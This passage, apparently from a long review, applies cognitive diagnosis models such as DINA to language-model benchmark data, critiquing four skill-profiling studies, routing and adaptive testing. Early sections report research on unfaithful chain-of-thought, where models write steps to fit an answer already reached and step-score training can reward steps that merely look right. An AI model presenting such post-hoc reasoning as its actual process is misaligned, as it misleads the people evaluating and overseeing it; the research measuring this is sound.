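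Garcia also gave models correct working followed by a wrong answer line. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters adopted the wrong answer 63% to 100% of the time. A 14-billion-parameter model did so 30% of the time and a 32-billion-parameter model about 1%, so the strongest current models may hardly be affected. Models can still make use of the working. On harder artificial problems whose last steps didn't state the answer, corrupting the first third of the solution cut accuracy by 77 points.

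### Reading the answer from activations

Another approach compares the written steps with the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Researchers train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict something from these numbers, such as the model's eventual answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied probes to two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At many points in each solution, they also made the model answer immediately, and had another language model guess from the text whether the first model had settled on an answer.

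On MMLU, where most questions test recall, the probes could often predict the final answer near the start, long before the text revealed it. On GPQA's hardest questions, the probes began close to chance and improved along with the text reader. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the two rates of improvement, where a value near zero means the text reader improved about as fast as the probes. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. GPT-OSS showed a weaker contrast between the benchmarks, with 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA.

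Even on easy questions, some of the writing reflected real uncertainty. Models backtracked or announced a sudden realization almost only in solutions where the probes showed a large change of answer.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models typically move from temporary guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before they stop writing. The later steps leave the answer's probability unchanged, and stopping once the answer was stable shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. A correct step near the end of a solution may therefore be a sound justification for the answer without having helped the model find it.

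Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested whether a model's early activations cause a decision or only predict it. The decision was whether to use an outside tool, and probes could sometimes predict it before the model had written a word. Shifting the activations in the direction the probe had identified reversed the choice in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The written reasoning then often justified the new choice.

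Other decisions form late. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning scored 0.64 to 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That was little better than a prediction from text alone. Probes at the end scored 0.976. *Why2Speak* also warns against relying on probes placed after the reasoning, because the activations there may simply contain the explanation the model has just written.

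### Tasks too hard to do without writing

The contrast Boppana and colleagues found between easy and hard questions suggests that written steps are most informative when the model can't answer without them. The best evidence for this comes from *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR gave three models math problems they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. Some clues stated the answer, while others required the model to solve a calculation or a brainteaser to find it. METR also measured how well each model could solve the clues by themselves, without writing out any steps.

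METR found that when a model needed written reasoning to use the clue, it almost always wrote out the steps. Of 21,272 such runs, only three plausibly hid both the steps and the use of a clue. This result depends on a generous definition of faithful reasoning, which requires every major step but not the truth about where the steps came from. For example, if the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a model could write that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, get 16, add 7 and answer 23, and METR would count the reasoning as faithful. When models also had to acknowledge the clue, they were not reliable even with complex clues, so the written steps that an answer depends on may not disclose its source.

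The researchers had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and they left out clues that a model couldn't solve consistently. Even if one model needs to write out its steps to do a task, a stronger model may not. In Boppana and colleagues' comparison of DeepSeek models on MMLU, probes at the start of the reasoning predicted the answer more accurately in larger models than in smaller ones.

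### Consequences for skill diagnosis

A DINA model fitted to final answers doesn't use the written steps, so unfaithful steps can't distort its profiles. They can distort the profiles from sequential DINA, which counts each correct step as evidence of a skill.

With the hypothetical slip rate of 0.1 and guess rate of 0.2 used earlier, one correct step raises the probability that an AI model has the skill from 0.5 to 0.82, and correct steps on two problems raise it to 0.95.

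Now suppose that in half of its solutions the AI model already has the answer and writes steps to fit, and that those steps are correct 95% of the time whether or not it has the skill. The chance of a correct step becomes 92.5% with the skill and 57.5% without it. One correct step should raise the probability that the model has the skill to only 0.62, and two should raise it to 0.72. An analyst who kept the original rates would be far too confident. A wrong step loses less of its value as evidence. After one, the odds that the skill is missing are 5.7:1 instead of 8:1.

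Unfaithful steps are less of a problem if the developer only wants to know what the model can write. A student using an AI tutor, for example, needs correct steps however the tutor found the answer. Faithfulness matters when the developer uses the steps to infer how the model reached its answer, for example to decide which missing skill caused a failure or to predict performance on problems whose answers the model hasn't memorized. Training on step scores can make this inference less reliable by rewarding steps that merely look right.

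Before using step scores in that way, a developer can gather response-process evidence on a sample of problems. The developer can first ask the model for answers without working and leave out the problems it solves. In the remaining problems, the developer can change an intermediate value and see whether the later steps and the answer change with it, provided no line states the answer in advance. The developer has to repeat these checks for each new model, since a stronger one may solve more of the problems without working.

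## Skill profiles estimated from AI benchmark results

Fitting a skill profile to final answers requires only a Q-matrix and a record of which items each AI model got right. Public leaderboards have such records for thousands of models. Four research groups have estimated skill profiles from this kind of data. Their methods differ greatly, but all raise the question of whether the profile adds anything useful to the total score and the ordinary subject scores.

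### DINA on the hardest MATH problems

Liu and colleagues took their data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on the AI platform Hugging Face. The data included answers from 4,491 language models to 1,324 problems from MATH's hardest level. They dropped every model and every problem with less than 5% correct answers, which left 2,765 models and 903 problems. This filter removed almost a third of the problems, so the profiles describe skill on problems that at least some models could solve.

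With 28 skills, ordinary expectation-maximization would need 268 million rows for each language model. The researchers' program avoids this by revising each model's profile one skill at a time, as Wang and colleagues' sampling method does. For each skill, it compares how probable the model's answers are with the skill and without it. This comparison depends only on items that require the skill and whose other required skills are already in the model's current profile. The program converts the result into a probability and uses it to draw a yes or no at random. A full round takes 28 draws per language model.

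In a constructed example, ten items depend on one skill, and each has a slip rate of 0.5 and a guess rate of 0.15, close to the averages in the study. A language model gets four right and six wrong. The odds that it has the skill are

(0.5/0.15)⁴ × (0.5/0.85)⁶ = 123 × 0.041 = 5.1

so the program gives it the skill with probability 0.84. With three right answers instead of four, the probability is 0.47. At these rates, then, a model "has" a skill once it solves about a third of the problems that depend on it, which is much less than a teacher would mean by mastery.

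The calculation also starts with a probability of 0.5 that the model has each skill. A final probability of 0.5 can therefore mean either that the model's answers contain no evidence about the skill or that they contain plenty of evidence, evenly balanced.

After drawing the profiles, the program draws the Q-matrix entries in the same way and recounts the slips and guesses. It adds the new counts to a running average, giving each successive round less weight so that the estimates settle. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of models, items and skills. A simulation with 3,000 examinees, 2,000 items and 30 skills took about seven minutes.

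The simulations recovered individual skills very well but complete profiles less reliably. The table shows the share of examinees for whom all 30 skills were estimated correctly, in simulations with 3,000 examinees and a mostly accurate starting Q-matrix.

| Number of items | Slip and guess rates of 0.2 | Slip and guess rates of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98% | 61% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 94% |

In the 61% case, the program got 98.2% of individual skills right. At that rate, the chance of getting all 30 skills right is only 0.982³⁰, or 0.58, if errors are independent. Increasing the number of examinees from 500 to 3,000 raised the share of fully correct profiles by just three points, because a profile depends mainly on that examinee's own answers. Doubling the number of items helped far more.

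On the real data, the average guess rate was 0.15, and the average slip rate was either 0.47 or 0.53, because the paper is inconsistent about what its parameter c means. It defines c as the chance that an examinee with all the required skills answers correctly, which would make the slip rate 1 − c, but then calls c the slipping parameter and reports an average of 0.53. The reported values are higher on problems that fewer models solved (a correlation of −0.88), which makes sense only if they are slip rates, so 0.53 is more likely. At either rate, an answer to a MATH problem separates models with and without the skills no better than an answer in the noisier simulations did. With 903 real items and 28 skills, expecting more than about 60% of the complete profiles to be right would be optimistic.

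When Liu and colleagues averaged each model's mastery probabilities over the 28 skills, the averages ranked the models almost exactly as plain accuracy did (a rank correlation of 0.96). They take this as support for the estimates, and it is reassuring, because a profile that ranked weak models above strong ones would be hard to believe. But it also means that the average adds little to plain accuracy, so any new information in a profile has to come from differences between one model's skills.

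Models built on DeepSeek averaged 0.58 on common divisors and multiples but only 0.20 on vector operations, while Qwen models mostly stayed between 0.55 and 0.75 across all skills. If these estimates are accurate, they would be useful to a developer choosing a model for work with vectors. Liu and colleagues don't report whether the profiles predict answers to problems outside the fitted data.

The researchers draw a less convincing general conclusion, that the models are strong in structured algebra and rule-based reasoning and weak in geometry and counting. Average mastery across all models ranged from 0.31 for modular arithmetic to 0.50 for integer constraints and for common divisors. But "Solve Equations" was among the weakest skills, at 0.39, and "Triangle Inequality" was among the strongest, at 0.49.

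The profiles also put LLaMA-2 above the newer LLaMA-3. Raw accuracy does too, at 28.5% for LLaMA-2 against 12.1% for LLaMA-3, 15.7% for LLaMA-3.1 and 11.9% for LLaMA-3.2, so the ranking isn't an artifact of DINA. The 5% cut-off may be partly responsible. If most LLaMA-2 models scored below it, only unusually good ones stayed in the data. Further training could also be a factor, because it can change a model a great deal and the family labels record only which model a leaderboard entry started from. The 28 numbers in a profile don't help to decide between these explanations.

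### One hundred skills across five benchmarks

Arda and colleagues did test their profiles on new items. They used 3,811 language models and 9,523 items from five benchmarks: MATH, GPQA, BBH (a large set of reasoning puzzles), MuSR (questions about long stories such as murder mysteries) and IFEval (a test of whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit).

Their system, SkillEval, replaces DINA's yes or no with a number between 0 and 1 for each of 100 skills. Each item has a difficulty on every skill and one overall discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. For each skill the item requires, the system calculates

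discrimination × (mastery − difficulty)

and a small neural network turns the results into a probability of a right answer. The network's weights can't be negative, so more mastery never lowers that probability. The system learns to predict an item's difficulty and discrimination from its text, which lets it make predictions about items that no model has answered.

The researchers first checked whether the profiles were reproducible. They trained SkillEval five times from different random starting points and compared the estimates for each skill. The average correlation between runs was 0.96, compared with about zero for IRTNet, a rival system with hundreds of unnamed abilities. Much of that difference comes from the Q-matrix, which ties each SkillEval skill to the same items in every run. IRTNet's abilities have no fixed meaning, so they can swap places or blend together from one run to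 the next. Even after the researchers rotated IRTNet's runs into the best possible alignment, the correlation was only 0.10 to 0.43.

However, all five runs used the same answers and the same Q-matrix. A correlation of 0.96 therefore rules out random variation in training but not badly labelled skills, which would be just as stable as well-labelled ones.

The next table shows how well three statistical models predicted whether individual answers were right, measured by *AUC*. This is the chance that a model gives a higher probability of being right to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

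| Statistical model | Items used in training | New items |
|---|---|---|
| Item response theory with one ability | 0.86 | cannot predict |
| IRTNet, 232 to 1,024 unnamed abilities | 0.81 to 0.82 | 0.75 |
| SkillEval, 100 named skills | 0.82 | 0.72 |

The simplest model did best on familiar items because it learns a separate difficulty and discrimination for each one, but it cannot estimate them for a new item. On new items, SkillEval did worse than IRTNet, which can use all of its abilities on every item.

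Another result suggests that skill differences contribute very little to the 0.72. The researchers held back 200 language models and, before using any of their answers, predicted how they would answer new items by giving all 200 the same average profile. The AUC within each model averaged 0.68. Individual profiles, each estimated from 7,618 of a model's answers, raised that average to 0.69. Some items are harder than others for nearly every model, and knowing which ones is almost enough to reach this accuracy.

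SkillEval predicted scores on whole benchmarks better than IRTNet did. Its predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.977 for MATH and 0.966 for IFEval, compared with 0.852 and 0.718 for IRTNet. Arda and colleagues argue that this matters more than predicting single answers, because researchers mostly want to compare models. That is reasonable, although skill profiles are supposed to improve on benchmark scores.

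### Sending each question to a suitable model

Profiles could still be useful for *model routing*, choosing an AI model for each question. SkillEval's router picks whichever of the 3,811 models has the highest predicted chance of answering correctly. Arda and colleagues compared it with always using the model that was most accurate in training, and with a router based on single-ability item response theory. The table shows the percentage of new items each method got right.

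| Method | All 1,905 items | MATH | BBH | GPQA | MuSR | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest single model | 61.6 | 37.5 | 71.6 | 37.0 | 52.9 | 81.0 |
| Single-ability router | 61.1 | 53.0 | 69.0 | 40.2 | 41.9 | 68.0 |
| SkillEval router | 65.7 | 54.2 | 73.5 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 82.0 |

SkillEval also beat IRTNet (63.1%) and a router that looks up the ten most similar training questions (62.1%). Its advantage persisted after retraining.

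Overall, SkillEval gets about 78 more questions right than the strongest single model, and 44 of those are on MATH. The single-ability router ranks all models on one scale, so it sends every question to the same model. That model is nearly as good as SkillEval's choices on MATH and GPQA. If we sent the MATH and GPQA questions to it and everything else to the strongest model, we would get about 64% right. We chose this rule with hindsight, but it uses only two models and requires knowing only which benchmark a question came from. The 100 skills would account for the remaining gain of about 1.5 percentage points.

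A cost-aware version of the router picks the cheapest model whose predicted chance of success exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.80, it matched the strongest model's accuracy almost exactly at a quarter of the computing cost. With 0.95, it was 3.7 percentage points more accurate at 37% of the cost. The router that looks up similar questions was more accurate when the budget was very small, but it never quite matched the strongest model's accuracy.

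On 723 of the 1,905 items (38%), at least one small model succeeded where the strongest model failed, which Arda and colleagues present as room for better routing. But the strongest model failed on only about 732 items, so for nearly every item it missed, at least one small model had the right answer. Many of the items are multiple-choice, and with thousands of models in the pool, a few will pick the right option by luck. No router could predict those successes, so the room for improvement is smaller than 38%.

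### Choosing questions to suit the model

*Leveraging computerized adaptive testing for cost-effective evaluation of large language models* (2026) estimates that testing an AI model once on a large medical benchmark can cost more than $1,000. *Computerized adaptive testing*, which many exams for people use, needs fewer questions because it chooses each one based on the previous answers.

For a new language model, SkillEval starts from the average profile of the 3,048 models it was trained on. At each turn, it picks the unused item with the largest value of

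p(1 − p) × number of skills the item requires

where p is the predicted chance of a right answer. An item with p = 0.5 and two skills scores 0.5, and one with p = 0.9 and a single skill scores 0.09. The rule therefore favours items whose outcome is uncertain and that test several skills at once. After each answer, the system updates the whole profile. It also uses the correlations between skills in the earlier models, so a right answer in algebra can raise the estimate for geometry.

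Arda and colleagues tried this on their 200 held-back models. The error columns show how far the predicted benchmark scores were from the real ones, in percentage points. Profile agreement is the correlation, averaged over skills, with profiles based on all 7,618 answers.

| Answers | Error, random items | Error, chosen items | Error, simple percentage correct | Agreement, random items | Agreement, chosen items |
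|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 | – | – | – |
| 20 | 7.5 | 6.1 | 21.7 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 500 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Answers to 20 chosen items predicted benchmark scores as well as answers to 100 random ones. This result, the most practical in the study, would help anyone who often tests new models. Simply counting right answers did much worse with small samples, partly because 20 random items may include only one or two from a small benchmark.

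The skill profiles improved more slowly, reaching an agreement of only 0.42 after 20 chosen items. Twenty items can't cover 100 skills, so much of an early profile reflects how skills were correlated in earlier models. That works for a typical new model, but one with an unusual weakness would look normal until the test included items that exposed it. Evaluators may care most about models like this.

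### What remains after removing the ordinary scores

A skill estimate can predict performance on that skill even if it reflects only a model's general strength. If strong models are good at everything, for example, they will have high estimates for dice problems and also score well on new dice problems. Arda and colleagues tested for this, and their result is the most informative in the four studies.

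For each skill, they correlated the mastery estimates with the models' accuracy on new items requiring that skill, after removing from both whatever a model's overall accuracy in training could predict. They repeated this with more detailed scores in place of overall accuracy. As a comparison, they shuffled which new items belonged to which skill within each benchmark, making the skill labels on those items meaningless.

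| Scores removed | Remaining correlation | With shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy on each of the 5 benchmarks | 0.135 | −0.02 |
| Accuracy on each of 38 subtasks | 0.021 | – |

Most of the 0.35 in the first row remains when the labels on the new items are shuffled, because the estimates also contain information about which benchmarks a model is good at. The 0.135 correlation in the second row seems to come from the skills themselves, but it accounts for less than 2% of the remaining differences between models. The skill estimates add almost nothing once we know a model's scores on the subtasks, such as BBH's separate puzzle types.

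One reason may be that the researchers told GPT-4o mini which benchmark and subtask each item came from when they asked it to name the item's skills. Some of the 100 skills are probably close to being new names for old subtasks. The correlations also understate the true relationship somewhat, because a score based on ten or twenty new items is noisy. Only 41 of the 100 skills had at least ten new items, so the test did not cover the other 59.

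A named skill should also carry over to a benchmark the system hasn't seen. To test this, Arda and colleagues trained SkillEval only on MATH, BBH and GPQA, then predicted answers on MuSR and IFEval. The AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Routing, which chooses a model for each question, matched the strongest single model on MuSR, at about 47% correct. On IFEval it got 41.0% correct, below both random choice (43.7%) and the strongest model (73.1%).

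Fourteen of the skills that IFEval requires had no training items, which explains part of the failure. But only 23% of IFEval's items involve these skills, and the other items use skills that the system had trained on. The estimate for a skill apparently depended heavily on the benchmark it came from, even when the skill had the same label.

The profiles showed one expected difference. In each of 81 pairs of models, one model had received additional training to follow instructions and the other had not. Fourteen skills differed clearly between the two groups. Eleven of these were higher in the instruction-trained models, and most of the eleven concerned following instructions.

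Arda and colleagues also looked for pairs of skills where models with one nearly always had the other, but not the reverse. For example, 52 of the 55 models that could solve dice-roll problems could also handle divisibility of factorials, but only 52 of the 167 models with the divisibility skill could solve dice-roll problems. This is weak evidence that models acquire divisibility first, because the method always puts the more common skill first by construction. The links also depended on the cut-off for mastery. There were 304 direct links at the standard cut-off, but only 29 appeared at all three cut-offs the researchers tried.

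*Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?* (Cui, Do and Sachan, 2026) compared eight language models with real students. The models often succeeded on a concept while failing on its prerequisites, and their knowledge structures had little in common. A high estimate for an advanced skill is therefore poor evidence that a language model has the basic ones.

### Checking an ability against its own items

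The other two studies report stronger results, but their tests were weaker. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) estimated 35 mathematical abilities for 41 language models, from small open models to GPT-5.1. Its 2,599 items came from the mathematics sections of MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, and from a 500-problem sample of MATH. Twenty-two of the abilities are areas of knowledge, such as polynomials, and 13 are kinds of thinking, such as diagnosing errors. The study used a neural statistical model very similar to SkillEval's.

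To validate each ability, the researchers compared the models' estimated levels of it with their accuracy on the items that require it. The rank correlation was above 0.7 in at least two of the three benchmarks for 18 abilities, and in all three for nine of them.

These same items had produced the estimates. Suppose a researcher picked 30 items at random and labelled them "geometry". The program would fit each model's "geometry" ability to its answers on those items, so models that got more of them right would tend to get higher estimates. The correlation would probably be strong even though the label was meaningless. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that the ability is real, although a low one would show a problem with the fitting.

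Zhang and colleagues also estimated the abilities separately on each benchmark and compared the results, which avoids this circularity. Nineteen abilities had more than ten items in every benchmark. For 14 of them, all three pairs of benchmarks agreed reasonably well, with correlations above 0.5. The median correlation over all comparisons was 0.66. This is better evidence, but the models differ so much in general strength that almost any two sets of mathematics problems would rank them similarly. To show that the abilities are distinct, the researchers would have to first remove the effect of overall accuracy, as Arda and colleagues did.

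Predictions for new items had high AUCs, between 0.80 and 0.89 for items from the same benchmark and between 0.77 and 0.86 for items from a different one. Predictions based on a model's overall accuracy had an AUC of 0.50, which was unavoidable because they give every item a model answers the same probability and so can't rank one item above another. The single-ability model used for comparison had the same limitation, because every new item was set to the same difficulty.

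A fairer comparison would use the same average profile for all 41 models. If calculus items are harder than arithmetic items for every model, that profile alone would predict a good deal. In Arda and colleagues' data, the average profile predicted almost as well as the individual ones. Without this comparison for the 41 models, we can't tell how much of the 0.80 to 0.89 comes from using each model's own profile.

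The Q-matrix is also questionable. It assigns "synthesis and evaluation" to 62% of the items but "procedure execution", which means calculating accurately, to none, even though almost any mathematics test requires it. "Procedure construction" has no items either, and four more abilities have between two and five items each across all three benchmarks. The program still produces a number for every ability, but the numbers for the two without items can't reflect the models' performance.

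The researchers repeated the analysis for physics, chemistry and computer science, using the same baselines for comparison, and obtained AUCs of 0.77 to 0.79. Chemistry had 58 abilities for 1,132 items, so sparse coverage is probably a problem there too.

### An expert-made test in finance

*From Scores to Skills* (Kuang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoided uneven coverage by using a newly written test. Three people with training in finance chose 70 concepts from China's exam for certified accountants, such as leases and fixed assets, and wrote three questions on each. One person wrote each question and the other two reviewed it. Thirty language models each answered all 210 questions ten times, and the researchers averaged the results. *Fine-grained evaluation of large language models in medicine* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied another form of cognitive diagnosis to medical knowledge.

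Kuang and colleagues' method, FinCDM, estimates mastery without slip or guess rates. It searches for a small number of hidden factors that can approximately reproduce two tables, the models' answers and the Q-matrix. Each question gets a weight on every factor, and the same weights must work for both tables. The program then combines each model's strength on the factors with each concept's links to them to calculate a mastery value for every model and concept.

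Models with the same accuracy could have quite different skill profiles. GLM-4 and GPT-4 both answered 63% of the questions correctly, but GLM-4 had a mastery value above 0.9 on 40 concepts and GPT-4 on 25. Doubao 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 84%, but Doubao was stronger on investment and financing decisions, and Gemini on leases and contingencies.

If such differences are real, a bank would want to know about them before choosing a model. But GLM-4's count of 40 mastered concepts is hard to reconcile with its accuracy of 63%, or about 132 right answers out of 210. If it had answered all three questions correctly on each mastered concept, those would make up 120 of its right answers. That would leave only 12 for the 90 questions on the other 30 concepts, which is worse than guessing among four options. The method probably counted some concepts as mastered even though GLM-4 made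 mistakes on them, because the hidden factors allow it to use evidence from related concepts. Some of this is unavoidable with only three questions per concept.

The researchers checked a diagnosis that Claude 3.5 lacked two concepts. The model had answered all six questions on those concepts incorrectly. Four of five outside experts, who didn't know the original labels, assigned all six questions to the same two concepts. This supports the labels but only weakly supports the diagnosis, since the six wrong answers already showed that the model had failed those questions.

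Chance could also have produced much of this pattern. Claude 3.5 got 26% of the questions wrong. If its errors had nothing to do with concepts, it would miss all three questions on a given concept with probability 0.26³, or about 0.018. Across 70 concepts, we would expect this to happen about 1.2 times, so finding two such concepts is not surprising. New questions on the same two concepts would have been a much better check.

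FinCDM also reproduced the models' answers with an AUC of 0.987, far above that of two other diagnostic methods. The researchers calculated this from the same answers they had used to fit FinCDM. A method with enough hidden factors can reproduce almost any table of answers, including its chance variation, so the figure doesn't indicate how well FinCDM would predict new answers.

### How much the profiles add

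The table puts the four studies side by side.

| | Liu and colleagues | Arda and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Kuang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 2,765 | 3,811 | 41 | 30 |
| Items | 903 | 9,523 | 2,599 | 210 |
| Skills | 28 | 100 | 35 | 70 |
| Source of the evidence | Agreement with accuracy | New items and new models | New items, without a fair baseline | The fitted answers |
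| Removed overall accuracy? | No | Yes | No | No |

Kuang and colleagues found AI models with the same total score but different skill profiles. This alone is weak evidence that the models' skills differ, because random errors in 70 estimates per model would also produce different profiles. The only study that removed the total score found that skills contributed a small but real amount beyond the benchmark scores and essentially nothing beyond the subtask scores.

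General strength is probably a large part of the reason. Arda and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of about 5,000 language models in which a single factor explained 79% of the variation across six benchmarks. That leaves little variation for a long list of skills to explain, and only some of the items test each skill.

Skill profiles are more likely to be useful when nobody has already sorted the items. MATH and BBH come with subtasks, so a developer can get a fairly detailed breakdown by counting right answers in each. The finance test has only its concept labels. For data like that, a simple first step would be to split the questions in half, estimate a profile from each half and see whether the strengths and weaknesses match. Liu and colleagues could check DeepSeek's apparent weakness on vectors this way, but Kuang and colleagues would need more than three questions per concept.

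The Q-matrix shows what a benchmark covers, which can be useful even if the profiles are not. Kuang and colleagues labelled 101 accounting questions from an existing Chinese benchmark and found that they covered only 38 of the 70 concepts, with 13 questions on commercial law. In Arda and colleagues' data, MATH, IFEval and GPQA together covered 98 of the 100 skills, and BBH's 5,761 items added just one more. A test designer can use these counts without estimating any AI model's skills, provided the labels are accurate.

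## Where the models' assumptions fail for AI systems

The skill profiles in the last section added little information beyond ordinary scores. One reason may be that cognitive diagnosis models make assumptions about examinees that fit a class of students better than a collection of language models.

### Skills that work only some of the time

DINA assumes that an examinee either has a skill or lacks it for the whole test. This is reasonable for students, who learn and forget little in an hour, and DINA's slip rate accounts for their occasional lapses. The assumption is harder to accept for language models when the fitted slip rate is about one half, as it was for the MATH problems.

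The three-item test from earlier shows how such a rate affects a diagnosis. Item 1 requires skill A, item 2 requires skill B and item 3 requires both, and the examinee gets only item 2 wrong. With s = 0.1 and g = 0.2, the probability that the examinee had skill B was 0.33. The next table uses s = 0.5 and g = 0.15, which are close to the MATH averages.

| Profile | Item 1 right | Item 2 wrong | Item 3 right | Likelihood | Posterior |
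|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither skill | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.019 | 0.09 |
| A only | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.064 | 0.29 |
| B only | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.05 |
| Both skills | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.57 |

The probability that the examinee has B is now 0.05 + 0.57 = 0.62, up from 0.5 before the test, even though the examinee failed the only item that isolates B. At these rates one right answer outweighs two wrong ones, so the success on item 3 raises the probability more than the failure on item 2 lowers it. As in the MATH profiles, "having" a skill means much less here than a developer would expect.

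Asking a model the same question repeatedly gives some idea of what these slips are. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 language models 544 questions that most people find easy, six times each. The questions come in families of four, an original and three variants that change names, order or pictures but keep the logic. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to get all four versions right on four tries each. Averaged over all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions a model missed on all six tries, and the rest from questions it got right on some tries and wrong on others.

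A model that always misses a question doesn't necessarily lack a skill the question requires. If it did, it should miss the question's variants too, and mostly it didn't. Gemini 4 Carbon, for instance, had on average a 93.8% chance of answering a question correctly four times out of four. If its failures on the four versions of a question were unrelated, it would do this for all four versions 77.4% of the time (0.938⁴). If a missing skill caused every failure, it would fail all four versions together and the figure would be close to 93.8%. The actual figure was 80.5%, which is closer to the figure for unrelated failures.

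Many failures therefore depended on something in one particular version of a question, and different models often failed the same version. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. DINA can give that item a high slip rate but can't explain what made it hard. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrongly, so failures on hard mathematics problems may not follow the same pattern.

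A language model's skills also depend on its settings. When Gemini 4 Carbon had less time to reason, its score on families of mathematical and symbolic questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its score on vision questions fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. The two settings would produce differently shaped profiles, so an analyst should treat them as two examinees. Requests to the same model name may also reach different models over time. Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash during the project and sent requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

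Asking the same question several times gives weaker evidence if an examinee tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose an examinee starts with even odds of having B and gets item 2 wrong on all five tries. If its slips are independent across tries, the odds that it lacks B are 14 to 1. But if half of the wrong answers from an examinee with B are ones it would repeat every time, it would fail all five tries at least 25% of the time, and no number of repeats could raise the odds above 4 to 1. Five different items that each require only B would still give odds of 14 to 1, as long as the repeated failures on different items are unrelated.

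*GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, is an extreme case of answers that aren't independent. It collected between 6,338 and 11,200 answers from each model, but the models repeated themselves so consistently that these answers gave only as much information as 214 to 296 independent ones.

Another repair is to measure mastery on a scale from 0 to 1, as Arda and colleagues do. In one simple version, an examinee with mastery m uses the skill on a proportion m of the items and otherwise guesses. With m = 0.45, s = 0.05 and g = 0.15, the chance of a right answer is 0.45 × 0.95 + 0.55 × 0.15 = 0.51. A model classified as having the skill but slipping half the time would have about the same success rate, but a mastery of 0.45 is less likely to mislead a developer than that classification. The mastery value still doesn't predict which items the model will fail.

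### Skills that build on one another

Teachers can often infer basic skills from advanced ones. A student who can solve quadratic equations can almost certainly solve linear ones. *Knowledge space theory*, which Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne introduced in 1985, makes it a rule that anyone who has mastered a concept has also mastered its prerequisites. Tamboli and colleagues describe the theory as a separate tradition that doesn't use a Q-matrix, but analysts can add the same rule to a cognitive diagnosis model. If eight skills form a chain in which each requires the one before, only nine of the 256 possible profiles remain, and analysts can tell them apart with a much shorter test.

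In September 2026, Cui and colleagues tested whether language models follow this rule. They gave eight models 4,118 school mathematics questions for which they had the answer records of 18,066 students. GPT-4.1 mini matched each question to concepts from New York State's mathematics standards, a list of 480 concepts with known prerequisites. Question A counted as a prerequisite of question B if every concept in A was a prerequisite of at least one concept in B. The average question had 16.4 prerequisite questions.

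Their first test looked at the questions each learner got right and checked whether the learner had also got the prerequisites right.

| Learner | Accuracy on all questions | Average share of prerequisites right | Questions with every prerequisite right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 21.7% | 35.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 61.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.6% | 74.8% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.1% | 82.0% | 27.3% |
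| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0% | 84.6% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 84.9% | 81.7% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 85.0% | 83.2% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3 80B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 48.2% |
| Students | 79.6% | 94.2% | 72.7% |

Cui and colleagues emphasize the last column, but slips strongly affect it. A model that had every skill and slipped on 5% of questions would get 16 out of 16 prerequisites right only 44% of the time. The students may also have had an easier task. Each model answered every question, whereas students using a practice system usually attempt only some of them. Students who attempt fewer prerequisites have fewer chances to miss one.

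The averages are better evidence. If success on a question had nothing to do with its prerequisites, and the prerequisites were about as hard as other questions, the average would equal the learner's overall accuracy. For the four most accurate models, the average is within about three percentage points of overall accuracy. For students, it is almost 15 points higher. Some of the students' difference could arise because prerequisite questions are easier for people, but there is little sign that these models' advanced skills depend on basic ones.

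In the second test, three worked examples preceded each of the 1,417 questions given to the models. Examples of prerequisites changed the accuracy of three Qwen models by −0.56, +0.70 and +0.50 percentage points. Examples of the same skill, or of questions with similar content, generally helped more, and random examples often helped as much. Cui and colleagues conclude that the models rely on pattern matching. The evidence is weak because a model that has already learned the prerequisites gains nothing from examples of them, and no students took this test for comparison.

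In the third test, the researchers checked whether stronger learners could answer the questions that weaker ones could. They scored the overlap on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 means the stronger learner got everything right that the weaker one did. Groups of students scored close to 1, while the pair of GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.38. However, a student group "knew" a question if more than half of its members got it right, which averages out individual slips, while each model had only one attempt. If weaker students got a question right 60% of the time and stronger ones 80%, both groups would count as knowing it, but an individual strong student would still miss it one time in five.

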